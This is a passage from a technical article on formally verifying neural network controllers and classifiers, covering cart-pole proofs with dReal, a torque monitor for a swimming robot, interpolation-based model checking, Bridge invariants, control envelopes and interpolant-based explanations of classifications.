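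A full run of 200 steps lasts only 4 seconds, and the formula suggests that the controller may fail in longer runs. To bring back a cart that has drifted left, a controller has to push it slightly further left first, so that the pole tips to the right, and then follow the pole. The extracted rule instead pushes right more readily the further left the cart is. A rough calculation with the linearised equations of motion, treating the rapid left and right pushes as a smooth average force, suggests that the rule keeps the pole up while the cart drifts away from the centre, with its offset growing about eightfold in 200 steps. A cart that starts near the centre can stay on the track for that long, but it would probably leave the track within the 500 steps that the newer version of the task allows.

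Average scores can hide rare failures too. *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023) studies a harder version of the cart-pole task, in which the controller must first swing the pole up. A network with 25 neurons had an average penalty of 404 over 100 runs with one numerical method for simulating the motion. With another method, the average was 1,413 and the standard deviation was 9,670, so a few runs must have gone very badly. The paper also reports a run, found by searching for bad behaviour, in which a symbolic controller (one given by an explicit formula) collected a penalty of 37,746 over 2,000 steps.

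### Adding one step of physics

The formulas can also support proofs that don't depend on sampled runs. Dathathri and colleagues ask whether the pole's angular velocity will stay between −0.5 and 0.5 one step from now if x, ẋ, θ and θ̇ all lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

The answer depends on the pole's angular acceleration. TigerControl, a library of control problems, computes it as

θ̈ = (g·sin θ − q·cos θ) / (l·(4/3 − m·cos²θ/M)), with q = (F + m·l·θ̇²·sin θ)/M.

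Here F is the push, M the total mass, m the pole's mass, l half the pole's length and g the acceleration due to gravity. In the standard simulation, F is −10 for "left" and 10 for "right", M is 1.1, m is 0.1, l is 0.5 and g is 9.8. These constants also appear in a version of the code by Google (2020). One step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the next angular velocity is θ̇ + 0.02·θ̈.

Linear arithmetic can't express sine and cosine, so Dathathri and colleagues used dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions that one of them, Gao, had introduced with Kong and Clarke in 2013. The proof needs two queries.

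1. Is there a state in the starting box that satisfies the formula for "left" and whose next angular velocity after a push to the left is outside the limit?
2. Is there a state in the starting box that satisfies the formula for "right" and whose next angular velocity after a push to the right is outside the limit?

If both answers are no, the property holds for the network. Whichever way the network pushes in a starting state, the state satisfies the formula for that action, and the query for that action has ruled out a violation. Neither query contains the network's weights or ReLUs. dReal proved the 0.5 limit in 0.124 seconds, not counting the minutes spent computing the formulas.

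This argument works only if the formulas are overapproximations, because the queries could miss a violation in a state that a formula omitted. However, some states then satisfy both formulas, so the queries also test pushes that the network would never make in those states.

A violation found with overapproximations may therefore be spurious. For example, the state x = 0.1, ẋ = −0.1, θ = 0 and θ̇ = 0.02 satisfies the formula for "left", because the second left-hand side is about −0.022, but the network may still push right there. A push to the left would raise the angular velocity to 0.313, which breaks a limit of 0.3. If the network pushes right, the next angular velocity is −0.273 and the limit holds.

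One can find genuine counterexamples by replacing each formula with the underapproximation for the same action. The network is certain to push right in every state outside the formula for "left", so any bad result of that push is one the network would actually produce. Underapproximations can't prove the property, because they leave out the undecided states. Dathathri and colleagues used them to test the stricter limit of 0.3, and dReal returned a counterexample in 0.037 seconds.

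dReal's numerical tolerance affects the two answers differently. The solver may loosen every constraint by a small number δ, as in the δ-decidability approach to sigmoid networks. An "unsatisfiable" answer still holds for the original constraints, so the proof for 0.5 is sound. A reported counterexample may satisfy only the loosened ones, so it may miss the limit by a tiny amount, or lie just outside the underapproximation, where the network's action is uncertain. The remedy is to run the network on the reported state and compute the next step.

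### Checking the two limits by hand

The equation is simple enough to check both results by hand. With the standard constants and an upright pole, a push to the left adds about 0.293 to the angular velocity, and a push to the right subtracts the same amount. These figures change slightly if the pole is leaning. After one push from the starting box, the angular velocity is at most about 0.42. It reaches this value when the pole starts out leaning right by 0.1 and turning right at 0.1, and the controller pushes left.

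The 0.5 limit therefore holds for every controller, including one that pushes at random. dReal could have proved it from the physics without a formula for the network, so the proof, though correct, gives no information about what the network learned.

Only some controllers satisfy the 0.3 limit. A controller that always chose the push leaving the pole turning more slowly would do so, never exceeding about 0.293 after one step.

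However, the paper's counterexample doesn't fit the standard constants. The paper reports a next angular velocity of −0.31 for the state x = −0.09, ẋ = −0.09, θ = 0 and θ̇ = 0.097. This state lies outside the formula for "left", so the network must push right, and the standard constants then give a next angular velocity of about −0.20, well within the limit. The usual tolerance of around 0.001 is too small to explain the difference. Either the state contains a misprint or the experiment used different constants.

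The conclusion still holds because another state breaks the limit. At x = ẋ = θ = 0 and θ̇ = −0.05, the second left-hand side is about −0.012, just above −0.015, so the network must push right although the pole is already turning left. The next angular velocity is about −0.34. The formula also shows the cause, which a perfect score doesn't reveal. When the pole starts to turn left, the network switches from "right" to "left" slightly too late.

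Both results cover a single step of 0.02 seconds from a small box of starting states. They can't be reused for the next step, because even the push that slows the pole most leaves it turning at 0.16 or more, which puts every state outside the box. A proof for the second step would have to start from a larger set.

*Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (2022) uses a different method to check whether the pole stays within 12° of upright for ten steps. It divides the starting box, between −0.05 and 0.05, into 160,000 smaller boxes. For each of three networks trained in different ways, all 100 sampled runs were safe, but the share that the method could prove safe was only 62% to 78%. These proofs apply to a linear approximation of the physics, whereas dReal handled the sine and cosine terms directly.

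### Monitoring a swimming robot

The second controller's task is to make a three-link robot swim forward through a viscous fluid as fast as possible. The state has eight numbers, which in the standard simulation are three angles and five velocities. The network has two hidden layers and outputs two torques, τ1 and τ2, one for each joint. Dathathri and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much the controller changes in each round of training.

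They treat a large torque, defined as |τ1| + |τ2| ≥ 1, as potentially unsafe. This condition is a union of four half-spaces, one for each combination of signs, so it can be used directly as the target set for the backward pass. Unlike the earlier examples, it doesn't involve a choice between classes.

A monitor watches the robot while it runs. The controller receives the true state, but the monitor receives a sensor reading in which each of the eight numbers may be off by up to 0.1. The monitor should flag the reading if any state within that margin of error would make the network produce a large torque.

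Dathathri and colleagues compute a formula φ that overapproximates the states leading to a large torque, so that the monitor doesn't have to analyse the whole network for every reading. The monitor then checks whether any state within 0.1 of the reading satisfies φ. Readings range from −2 to 2 in each dimension, so φ has to cover states from −2.1 to 2.1.

The monitor can't miss a large torque in this range. If the true state produces a large torque, it satisfies φ. The true state also lies within 0.1 of the reading, so the solver will find it or another such state.

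Dathathri and colleagues timed the check on 50 states seen during training. Z3 took 0.14 seconds on average. They want the monitor to respond almost instantly, but the standard simulation updates the torques every 0.04 seconds, so an average check would take more than three updates. They suggest checking the polytopes of φ in parallel. A general solver may not be necessary at all, because the check is elementary for a single half-space. Some state within 0.1 of the reading r satisfies a1·x1 + … + a8·x8 ≥ b exactly when

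a1·r1 + … + a8·r8 + 0.1·(|a1| + … + |a8|) ≥ b.

A polytope with several sides needs a small linear program, which is still much easier than a query containing ReLUs.

The method can raise false alarms for two reasons. First, because of noise, the monitor has to flag a reading if a nearby state would produce a large torque, even if the true state doesn't. In eight dimensions, this moves the boundary of a half-space outwards by 0.1 to 0.28, depending on its direction, and no better formula can avoid this. Second, φ is an overapproximation, so it may contain states in which the network's torques are small, especially as samples are sparse in eight dimensions.

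Dathathri and colleagues measure neither effect. They report how long the 50 checks took, but not how many readings the monitor flagged or how many of those alarms an exact check would have confirmed. Without these figures, readers can't judge whether the monitor is useful, because a monitor that flagged every reading would also never miss a large torque and would be faster. Running an exact verifier on the same 50 readings would have given both the false-alarm rate due to φ and a time to compare with 0.14 seconds.

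The printed condition also never flags a reading outside the range from −2 to 2, however large the torque. All 50 test states came from inside this range, and the paper doesn't say how often the swimming robot leaves it. A practical monitor would have to treat out-of-range readings as alarms or compute φ for a wider range.

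## Proving a network-controlled system safe for any number of steps

The cart-pole proof covers one step and can't be repeated, because every possible next state lies outside the box of starting states. A proof for any number of steps needs a set of states that contains every starting state, contains no bad state, and is closed, meaning no step of the system leaves it. Such a set is an inductive invariant, and Rümmer calls the three requirements initiation, sufficiency and consecution. Every run that starts in the set stays in it, so checking the set requires reasoning about only one step of the system, however long the runs are.

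A system can have many inductive invariants. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2026) describe the smallest, which is the set of all reachable states, and the largest, which is the set of all states from which the system can't reach a bad one. A verifier needs only one invariant, which can be any set between these two that is closed under the system's transitions.

### Collecting interpolants until the set closes

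Bounded model checking writes all runs of up to a fixed number of steps as one formula and uses a solver to search for a run that reaches a bad state. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", runs up to that length are safe, but longer ones may not be. McMillan (2003), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking*, showed how to turn such a result into an inductive invariant, a method known as interpolation-based model checking.

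The method keeps a set R, which at first contains only the starting states, and a number k of steps to look ahead. Each query has two parts.

- A requires that some state in R leads to a state s in one step.
- B requires that s is bad or leads to a bad state within k further steps.

The shared variables are those that describe s, so an interpolant describes a set of states. The method then proceeds as follows.

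1. Ask a solver whether A and B have a common solution.
2. If they don't, take an interpolant P. If P lies inside R, stop, because the system is safe.
3. If P contains new states, add them to R and return to step 1.
4. If A and B do have a common solution, check whether R still contains only the starting states. If so, the solution is a real run to a bad state. If not, discard R and start again with a larger k.

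A implies P, so P contains every state the system can reach from R in one step. When P lies inside R, no step leaves R. R also contains the starting states, and it contains no bad states because every interpolant added to it contradicts B. R is therefore an inductive invariant.

Step 4 deals with false alarms. P is an overapproximation, so after the first round R may contain states that the system never reaches. A run from one of these states to a bad state does not show that the real system is unsafe. Increasing k helps because P must then exclude every state that can reach a bad state within that larger number of steps, so fewer dangerous states enter R. *Augmenting Interpolation-Based Model Checking with Auxiliary Invariants (Extended Version)* (2024) describes the method as an outer stage that increases k and an inner stage that collects interpolants.

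McMillan proved that the method always ends for systems with finitely many states, such as circuits. Each state that can reach a bad one has a shortest path there, and the reverse depth is the number of steps in the longest of these paths. Once k is at least the reverse depth, P can't contain any state that ever reaches a bad one, so there are no more false alarms. R then grows in every round until it closes, which must happen because there are finitely many states. In practice the method often finishes with a much smaller k.

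McMillan tested interpolation on 20 properties of part of a Sun microprocessor, with about 50 to 350 state variables per problem. The standard method of the time verified none of them within 1,800 seconds, while interpolation verified 19. He mentioned systems with infinitely many states only as a possible extension. A controlled machine normally has infinitely many states because its positions and speeds are real numbers.

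### A clipped controller

The following example, constructed for illustration, shows what can go wrong with real-valued states. The state is a single number x, which doubles at every step unless a controller counteracts it. The controller computes

u = clip(1.5x, −1, 1),

which is 1.5x cut off at −1 and 1, and the next state is x′ = 2x − u. Two ReLUs are enough to build the controller, since

u = max(0, 1.5x + 1) − max(0, 1.5x − 1) − 1.

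When x is between −2/3 and 2/3, the controller is within its limits and x′ = 0.5x, so the state moves towards zero. Above 2/3, the controller is at its limit and x′ = 2x − 1. A state between 2/3 and 1 still shrinks, a state at exactly 1 stays there, and a state above 1 doubles its distance from 1 at every step. The behaviour is symmetric for negative x.

Let the starting states be those with |x| ≤ 0.5 and the bad states those with |x| ≥ 2. One step from the starting states leads exactly to |x| ≤ 0.25, which is the strongest interpolant. This set lies inside the starting set, so the method stops in the first round with |x| ≤ 0.5 as the invariant. The Farkas recipe gives the same interpolant, because multiplying x ≤ 0.5 by 0.5 and adding x′ = 0.5x gives x′ ≤ 0.25.

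The weakest interpolant contains every state that can't reach a bad one within k steps. It has the form |x| < c, where c depends on k.

| k | Limit c | Limit one step later | A false alarm in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.6, 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6 |

The bound is 1 + 1/2^k, which approaches 1 as k grows but never reaches it. For every k, the interpolant admits some states above 1, which drift away and cause a false alarm. The method restarts with a larger k and fails the same way, so it never terminates, even though the system is safe and has a simple invariant. The termination proof doesn't apply because the reverse depth is infinite: a state at 1 + 1/2^n needs n steps to reach 2, and n can be arbitrarily large.

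Other interpolants fall between these two. A limit between 0.25 and 0.5 completes the proof at once. A limit between 0.5 and 1 enlarges R, but the proof can still succeed if the next interpolants are tight enough. Any limit above 1 makes the current attempt end in a false alarm.

The strongest interpolant isn't always the best choice either. Suppose the starting states range from 0.4 to 0.5. One step leads to states from 0.2 to 0.25, the next to states from 0.1 to 0.125, and so on. The strongest interpolants add a smaller interval in every round, so R never stops growing. The looser interpolant |x| ≤ 0.25 fills the gap around zero. One step from the enlarged R leads only to states already in it, so a tight interpolant in the next round completes the proof.

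Weak interpolants cause the same trouble in practice. Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2022), in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited*, applied the method to C programs. They first treated every statement as a step and used an extra variable to track the program position. Many queries then had no solution because no path of that length led to the error, and the interpolants mostly described the position and left out the program's data. This version proved 11 of 505 correct programs, none by finding a closed set. When they encoded a whole pass through a loop as one step, the interpolants had to describe the data, and the method became competitive with other software verifiers. A controller that acts at regular intervals already has this form, with one loop and no position to track.

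### A bridge between network and environment

If someone already has a candidate for the invariant, only the check remains. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, address the hardest part of it, which is to show that no step leaves the candidate set. Let s be the state, a the network's output and s′ the next state. The condition is

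candidate(s) and a = network(s) and step(s, a, s′) together imply candidate(s′).

Existing tools struggle with this formula. A general SMT solver can't cope with a large network. Network verifiers can, but they don't accept constraints such as x′ = x + 0.1a, which combine the network's input with its output. Zhou and Tripakis therefore introduce an intermediate formula called Bridge and check two smaller conditions:

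1. candidate(s) and a = network(s) imply Bridge(s, a);
2. Bridge(s, a) and step(s, a, s′) imply candidate(s′).

The first condition doesn't involve the environment, and the second doesn't involve the network. Together they imply the original condition.

The algorithm builds Bridge from boxes. It starts with the whole candidate set as one box and uses the bound-propagation tool AutoLiRPA to compute a range that contains all the network's outputs for states in that box. The solver Z3 then checks whether every combination of a state in the box and an output in the range leads back into the candidate set. If so, the box and its output range become part of Bridge. If every combination leads out of the candidate set, the algorithm reports that the set isn't closed. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half along each dimension and repeats the process on the pieces. The first condition needs no separate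 check because the computed ranges are guaranteed to contain the network's outputs.

For the clipped controller and the candidate |x| ≤ 0.5, the algorithm first finds that u lies between −0.75 and 0.75. This bound is too loose, since x = 0.5 and u = −0.75 would lead to 1.75. The real controller never outputs −0.75 at x = 0.5, but the box allows it. Repeated halving produces the following three boxes and their mirror images.

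| State x | Output u | Next state 2x − u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.375 | −0.375 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.375 to 0.5625 | −0.0625 to 0.375 |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.5625 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.4375 |

All next states stay within the candidate set, so the six boxes together form a valid Bridge.

### Bridge as an interpolant

Bridge meets the definition of an interpolant. Let A be "candidate(s) and a = network(s)", and let B be "step(s, a, s′) and not candidate(s′)". The first condition is that A implies Bridge, and the second is that Bridge contradicts B. Bridge contains only s and a, the variables that A and B share. The cut comes after the network's last layer, rather than between layers as in earlier examples, and the environment takes the place of the later layers. Zhou and Tripakis don't call Bridge an interpolant or use an interpolation procedure to find it.

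The connection explains their observation, shown with a small counter, that a formula about the network's output alone may not work as a Bridge, even if the candidate is closed. The environment also depends on the current state s, so s is a shared variable too. Craig's theorem guarantees an interpolant that may use all the shared variables, but not one restricted to some of them. The clipped controller is another example, because the best formula about u alone, |u| ≤ 0.75, fails as shown above.

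An interpolant taken from a proof could also be much shorter than a list of boxes. In the clipped example, A contains u = 1.5x and |x| ≤ 0.5, so the Farkas recipe gives

−0.25 ≤ 2x − u ≤ 0.25.

These two inequalities replace all six boxes because they capture how the output depends on the state. However, the method needs a refutation that covers the network and the environment together, and general solvers fail to finish computing it for larger networks.

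### The maze experiments

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on an object moving in a plane. Its position is (x, y), the network outputs a and b, and each step adds 0.1a to x and 0.1b to y. The object starts with x between 0.3 and 0.4 and y between 0.6 and 0.7. It must stay where x is between 0.22 and 0.98 and y between 0.54 and 0.98. The candidate invariant is a slightly smaller box, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. In a second version, noise multiplies each movement by an unknown factor between 0.5 and 1.

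The controllers have two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons. The baseline is Z3 on the undivided formula, with a one-hour time limit. Times are in seconds.

| Neurons | Z3 alone | With Bridge | Z3 alone, noise | With Bridge, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 32 | 51.59 | 0.73 | 39.73 | 0.83 |
| 2 × 48 | 410.14 | 0.52 | 3,002.20 | 0.42 |
| 2 × 56 | 1,203.76 | 0.42 | timeout | 0.46 |
| 2 × 128 | timeout | 2.21 | timeout | 1.43 |
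| 2 × 1,024 | timeout | 1.94 | timeout | 5.23 |

The method reached an answer for all nine network sizes in both versions. Larger networks tend to need more splits, but the number of splits grows more slowly than the number of neurons. The largest network has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest, but the number of splits rises only from 12 to 38 without noise and from 14 to 102 with noise. Each split replaces one box with four, so without noise Bridge consists of 37 boxes for the smallest network and 115 for the largest.

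For the noise-free network with 2 × 128 neurons, the candidate turned out not to be closed. This doesn't mean that the system is unsafe, because the object may never reach the states from which it would leave the box. Zhou and Tripakis also used two other tools, NNV and JuliaReach, to compute the reachable positions over 50 steps. Both finished within seconds, but each failed to prove safety for two of the nine networks because its overapproximation grew too large. They write in the appendix that the Bridge method verified safety in every case, but it did not do so for the noise-free 2 × 128 network. NNV and JuliaReach both verified that network, though only for 50 steps.

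The maze is an easy test because it has only two state variables and no velocities. Each split produces 2^d boxes for d variables, which makes 4 for the maze, 16 for the cart-pole and 256 for the swimming robot. If a system has a position and a velocity, a single box that allows positive velocities can't be an invariant, because an object at the box's upper position limit that is still moving upwards leaves the box in the next step. A cart-pole invariant would therefore need slanted boundaries or a staircase of many boxes.

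The method also needs a person to supply the candidate, whereas interpolation-based model checking generates its own. Zhou and Tripakis list automatic generation as future work.

### Control envelopes

The condition at the boundary between network and environment can also come from the environment's side. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts with a control envelope, a rule that lists all the actions a controller may take in each state. Engineers first prove that any controller that follows the rule is safe for unlimited time. The proof uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that interact with continuous motion, so it covers both the control decisions and the time between them.

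The main example is a car following another car that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits keeping the current speed, or choosing another acceleration, only if certain conditions on the distance and relative speed hold. An existing procedure called ModelPlex derives a monitor from the safety proof. The monitor is a formula stating which new accelerations the envelope permits in the current state. A network verifier then searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but where the network's choice violates the monitor. If there is none, the network stays within the envelope in every state that satisfies the invariant, so the safety proof also applies to the car controlled by the network.

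The formula "invariant and monitor" has the same role as Bridge. The invariant and the network together imply it, and the safety proof shows that no action it permits takes the system out of the invariant. So it separates the network from the dangerous behaviour of the environment, though B now contains differential equations and lies outside linear arithmetic.

The clipped example shows how the two approaches differ. The environment alone, without any knowledge of the network, requires

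−0.5 ≤ 2x − u ≤ 0.5

for every x in the candidate set. Within that set, this is the weakest condition that works, and it applies to every controller. The earlier condition with ±0.25 describes one particular network. If retraining changed the controller to u = 1.2x near zero, 2x − u could reach 0.4. This would violate the tighter condition but still satisfy the weaker one, and the proof about the environment could be used again unchanged.

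This approach makes the network verifier's task more complicated. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the conditions contain polynomials, and most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, which replaces the polynomials with linear approximations and splits the problem into pieces that existing verifiers can handle. If a verifier returns a counterexample, Mosaic extends it to the surrounding region in which every ReLU keeps its phase. The network is linear there, so an SMT solver can check the original polynomials exactly, without encoding any ReLUs.

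They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, each with six hidden layers of 45 neurons. The envelope came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. For an intruder in level flight, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed in about 20 minutes each. The other six failed, and the tool took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list every region with a violation. One network had 49,428 such regions. In one example, the previous advisory was to climb, the network reversed it to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close to the intruder six seconds later.

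The proof for "do not climb" needed the exact check because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples. The two positive results do not cover the "clear of conflict" advisory, and a partial search with climbing or descending intruders found violations for both networks.

Violating an envelope doesn't always lead to an accident, because the envelope may forbid harmless actions. Teuber and colleagues therefore also give concrete examples of flights that end in a near collision.

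### Interpolation with a network in the loop

No published work appears to apply interpolation-based model checking to a system with a neural network in the loop. The solver iSAT3 comes closest to having the necessary parts. It handles functions such as exp and cos, and it includes a model checker, based on Craig interpolation, that engineers use on embedded software.

Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, used iSAT3 on a cart-pole controlled by a sigmoid network, but only for bounded model checking. Translating the network and the physics into the solver's language took over 400 constraints, and the solver then handled at most three steps within 15 minutes. They next added special functions that compute ranges for the next state and the network's output directly, which hides the intermediate variables from the solver. With these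 functions, a simple query about which states are reachable took 75 seconds for 500 steps (ten seconds of simulated motion). The harder query of whether the system can reach a particular set of states took 1.7 seconds for ten steps, the longest run they report for it. They say this doesn't solve the safety problem, and they suggest stability theory, not interpolation, as a next step. Grundt (2022), in *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT*, also found that a built-in routine for the sigmoid performed at least as well as an encoding in basic arithmetic.

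Other researchers have used interpolants on control loops without networks. *Nonlinear Craig Interpolant Generation* (2019) searches for loop invariants by interpolating between the states reached so far and the states known to lead to an error, and one of its examples controls a car's acceleration. In control theory, a barrier certificate is a function whose sign separates the reachable states from the bad ones. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) replaces this one function with several, whose combined regions form the invariant, much as R combines the interpolants. *Interpolation-Inspired Closure Certificates* (2026) extends the idea to properties such as "eventually always". It finds the functions with sum-of-squares optimisation or from sampled states, so it uses the structure of the method but does not extract interpolants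 from proofs.

Query size is probably the main obstacle. A query that extends k steps ahead contains k + 1 copies of the network. In the maze experiments, Z3 timed out on a single copy with 128 ReLUs, and a solver that also has to produce an interpolant is unlikely to do better. The fast network verifiers generally don't produce interpolants.

One way around this would be to first replace the network with short formulas, such as the cart-pole formulas for "left" and "right". These are overapproximations, so an invariant for a system that may make any push they allow would also hold for the real controller. A useful invariant may not exist, though, since the controller based on the formula for "left" seems to let the cart drift slowly off its track.

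## Explaining classifications with interpolants taken from proofs

General SMT solvers perform poorly on questions about a set of inputs to a network, but they do much better when the constraints fix the value of every input feature. Labbaf and colleagues use this to explain individual classifications. A solver proves that the network can't give a particular input any other class, and the interpolant from the proof describes a region of inputs that must receive the same class.

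Treating interpolants as explanations is an older idea, which *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* (2020) traces to the philosophers Hintikka and Halonen. That paper adapts interpolants to statistical inference, using short statements about a hidden layer that connect an input to the network's prediction statistically, without a logical guarantee. Labbaf and colleagues keep the guarantee and state the explanation in terms of the inputs.

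### A region that guarantees the class

A space explanation of class c is a formula over the inputs such that the network assigns c to every permitted input that satisfies it. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (2026), illustrate this with a network that has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two ReLUs,

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 + x3) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1 − x3).

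The score of class 1 is h1 − 4·h2, the score of class 2 is its negative, and ties go to class 1. At the sample (1, 1, 3), h1 is 5 and h2 is 0, so the scores are 5 and −5 and the sample is assigned to class 1. Three kinds of explanation are possible for this sample.

| Kind | Example | Shape in the input cube |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive: some inputs keep their values, the rest are free | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | a line |
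| Interval: each input has its own range | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 | a box |
| Space: any formula | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | a prism |

Abductive and interval explanations are special cases of space explanations. Only the formula in the last row relates two inputs to each other, by letting a large x1 make up for a small x3.

To find such a formula, Labbaf and colleagues divide the constraints as described earlier. A is the sample, and B combines the network, the input ranges and the condition "class 2 has the higher score". The interpolant overapproximates the sample but excludes every permitted input in class 2, so it underapproximates the region of class 1. In this network, class 1 consists of the inputs with 4·x2 ≤ 6·x1 + 5·x3, which make up 91% of the cube, while the prism covers 50%.

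### How the solver builds the formula

In an SMT solver, a SAT solver chooses cases, such as the phase of each ReLU, and an arithmetic procedure based on the simplex method checks whether the resulting inequalities have a solution. If there is no solution, the Farkas recipe gives an interpolant for that case. According to *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016), the solver can read the necessary weights directly from the simplex table it has already computed. *Proof Tree Preserving Interpolation* (2017) describes how the solver then combines these partial interpolants along its propositional proof.

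Labbaf and colleagues use McMillan's rule for this step. Every ReLU belongs to B here, so the rule joins the cases with "and". If each case contributes one half-space, the result is a convex region.

In the example, class 2 can win only if h2 is positive, because h1 is never negative. B therefore requires x2 > x1 + x3. At the sample, x1 + x3 is 4, so the solver can reach a contradiction using either the sample's value x2 = 1 or the range limit x2 ≤ 4 from B. The two proofs lead to different interpolants, and SpEXplAIn, the group's tool, offers five ways to extract one from either proof.

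| Variant | Construction in each case | Proof using x2 = 1 | Proof using x2 ≤ 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | A-side sum, split into separate inequalities | x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 (5%) | x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 (19%) |
| strong | A-side sum | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 3 (32%) | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) |
| mid | halfway between strong and weak | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 1.5 (59%) | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) |
| weak | negation of the B-side sum | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 0 (83%) | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 (50%) |
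| weaker | negation of the B-side sum after splitting | x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 0 (83%) | x1 + x3 ≥ x2 or x2 > 4 (83%) |

The percentages give each region's share of the cube. Like the interpolants, they come from working the example by hand. Within a column, each formula implies the one below it. For the dual versions, "weak" and "weaker", the algorithm swaps A and B, computes an interpolant, and negates it. Negation turns "and" into "or", so "weaker" can produce regions that are not convex.

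A "strong" half-space always has the sample on its boundary, because A consists of equations such as x1 = 1, which make the A-side sum hold with equality at the sample. Some arbitrarily small changes to the input therefore leave the region, even when the sample is far from the network's decision boundary. The "mid" and "weak" half-spaces usually leave some room around the sample.

In *Using linear algebra in decomposition of Farkas interpolants*, Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2021) developed, for a different purpose, the splitting that "stronger" uses. They consider a loop that starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and repeatedly adds y to x and 1 to y. The goal is to prove that x never becomes negative. A verifier using ordinary Farkas interpolants proposes x + y ≥ 0, then x + 2y ≥ 0, then x + 3y ≥ 0, and never finishes. Splitting the initial sum gives x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, which together form an invariant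 and complete the proof at once.

The method splits a sum wherever the pieces contain only shared variables. In a program, this keeps useful groups of variables together. Here, each constraint on the sample contains a single input and all inputs are shared, so the sum breaks up completely and the relationships between inputs are lost. If some cases of the proof also need an upper bound on an input and others a lower bound, the two bounds together fix the input at its original value. This probably explains why "stronger" performs so badly in the experiments.

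### Generalize, Reduce and Capture

SpEXplAIn has three strategies, which users can apply one after another. *Generalize* computes an interpolant, starting either from a sample or from a region that an earlier method has proved to belong to the class. The new region always contains the starting sample or region.

*Reduce* looks for an unsatisfiable core by dropping inequalities from the explanation as long as the rest still contradicts B. Each inequality it drops can only enlarge the region. For example, any two of the inequalities x1 ≥ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3 guarantee class 1, but no single one does, so *Reduce* can drop one of the three. An ordinary core may still contain unnecessary inequalities, and removing them all to get an irreducible core takes many more solver calls. There can be several irreducible cores, as in this example, and they extend the region in different directions.

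*Capture* focuses on a few chosen inputs by leaving only their values in A and moving the sample's other values to B. The interpolant can then contain only the chosen inputs, and the final explanation adds the other inputs' fixed values. For example, with x3 fixed at 3, capturing x1 and x2 can give x2 ≤ x1 + 3. This formula is easy to plot next to the network's decision boundary, but it holds only for x3 = 3.

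### Experiments on patients and digits

Labbaf and colleagues tested the strategies on three fully connected networks.

- The heart-attack network predicts high or low risk from 13 medical measurements and has one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The test used 303 samples.
- The obesity network assigns one of seven classes from 15 facts about a person's habits and condition. It has hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons, and the test used 50 samples.
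- The digit network reads MNIST images of 784 pixels and has one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The test also used 50 samples.

*Generalize* took about 0.04 seconds per sample on the heart-attack network, 0.3 seconds on the obesity network and 10 seconds on the digits. The choice of variant hardly affected the time but strongly affected the result. In the next table, "relaxed" is the share of inputs that the explanation no longer fixes at a single value, and the terms are the equations and inequalities in the formula.

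| Variant | Heart: relaxed | Heart: terms | Obesity: relaxed | Obesity: terms | Digits: relaxed | Digits: terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stronger | 0% | 20.1 | 0% | 29.0 | 0% | 927.3 |
| strong | 97% | 51.0 | 72% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| mid | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 45.8 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weak | 100% | 51.0 | 100% | 46.1 | 100% | 209.0 |
| weaker | 100% | 198.2 | 100% | 64.1 | 100% | 67,330.6 |

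"Stronger" did not relax anything, so its formulas only restate the sample. "Weaker" produced the largest regions, but its average formula on the digits had more than 67,000 terms.

The sizes in the three middle rows are almost exactly one inequality for each ReLU plus one for each competing class, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss: 50 + 1 for the heart-attack network, 40 + 6 for obesity and 200 + 9 for the digits. We would expect this if the proof first rules out the opposite phase of every ReLU at the sample and then rules out each other class. The region would then stay within a single linear piece of the network and stop wherever a ReLU switches, even if the class doesn't change there. In the small example, the "weak" region x2 ≤ x1 + x3 also ends exactly where h2 becomes active, although class 1 continues beyond that boundary.

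The results of *Reduce* support this reading, because most of the inequalities are unnecessary. On the heart-attack network, an ordinary core shortened the "strong" formulas from 51 terms to 44.6, and an irreducible core shortened them to 3.8. The irreducible core took 16.8 seconds per sample, about 400 times as long as the interpolation. For "weak", the irreducible core left 6.4 terms and took 8 seconds.

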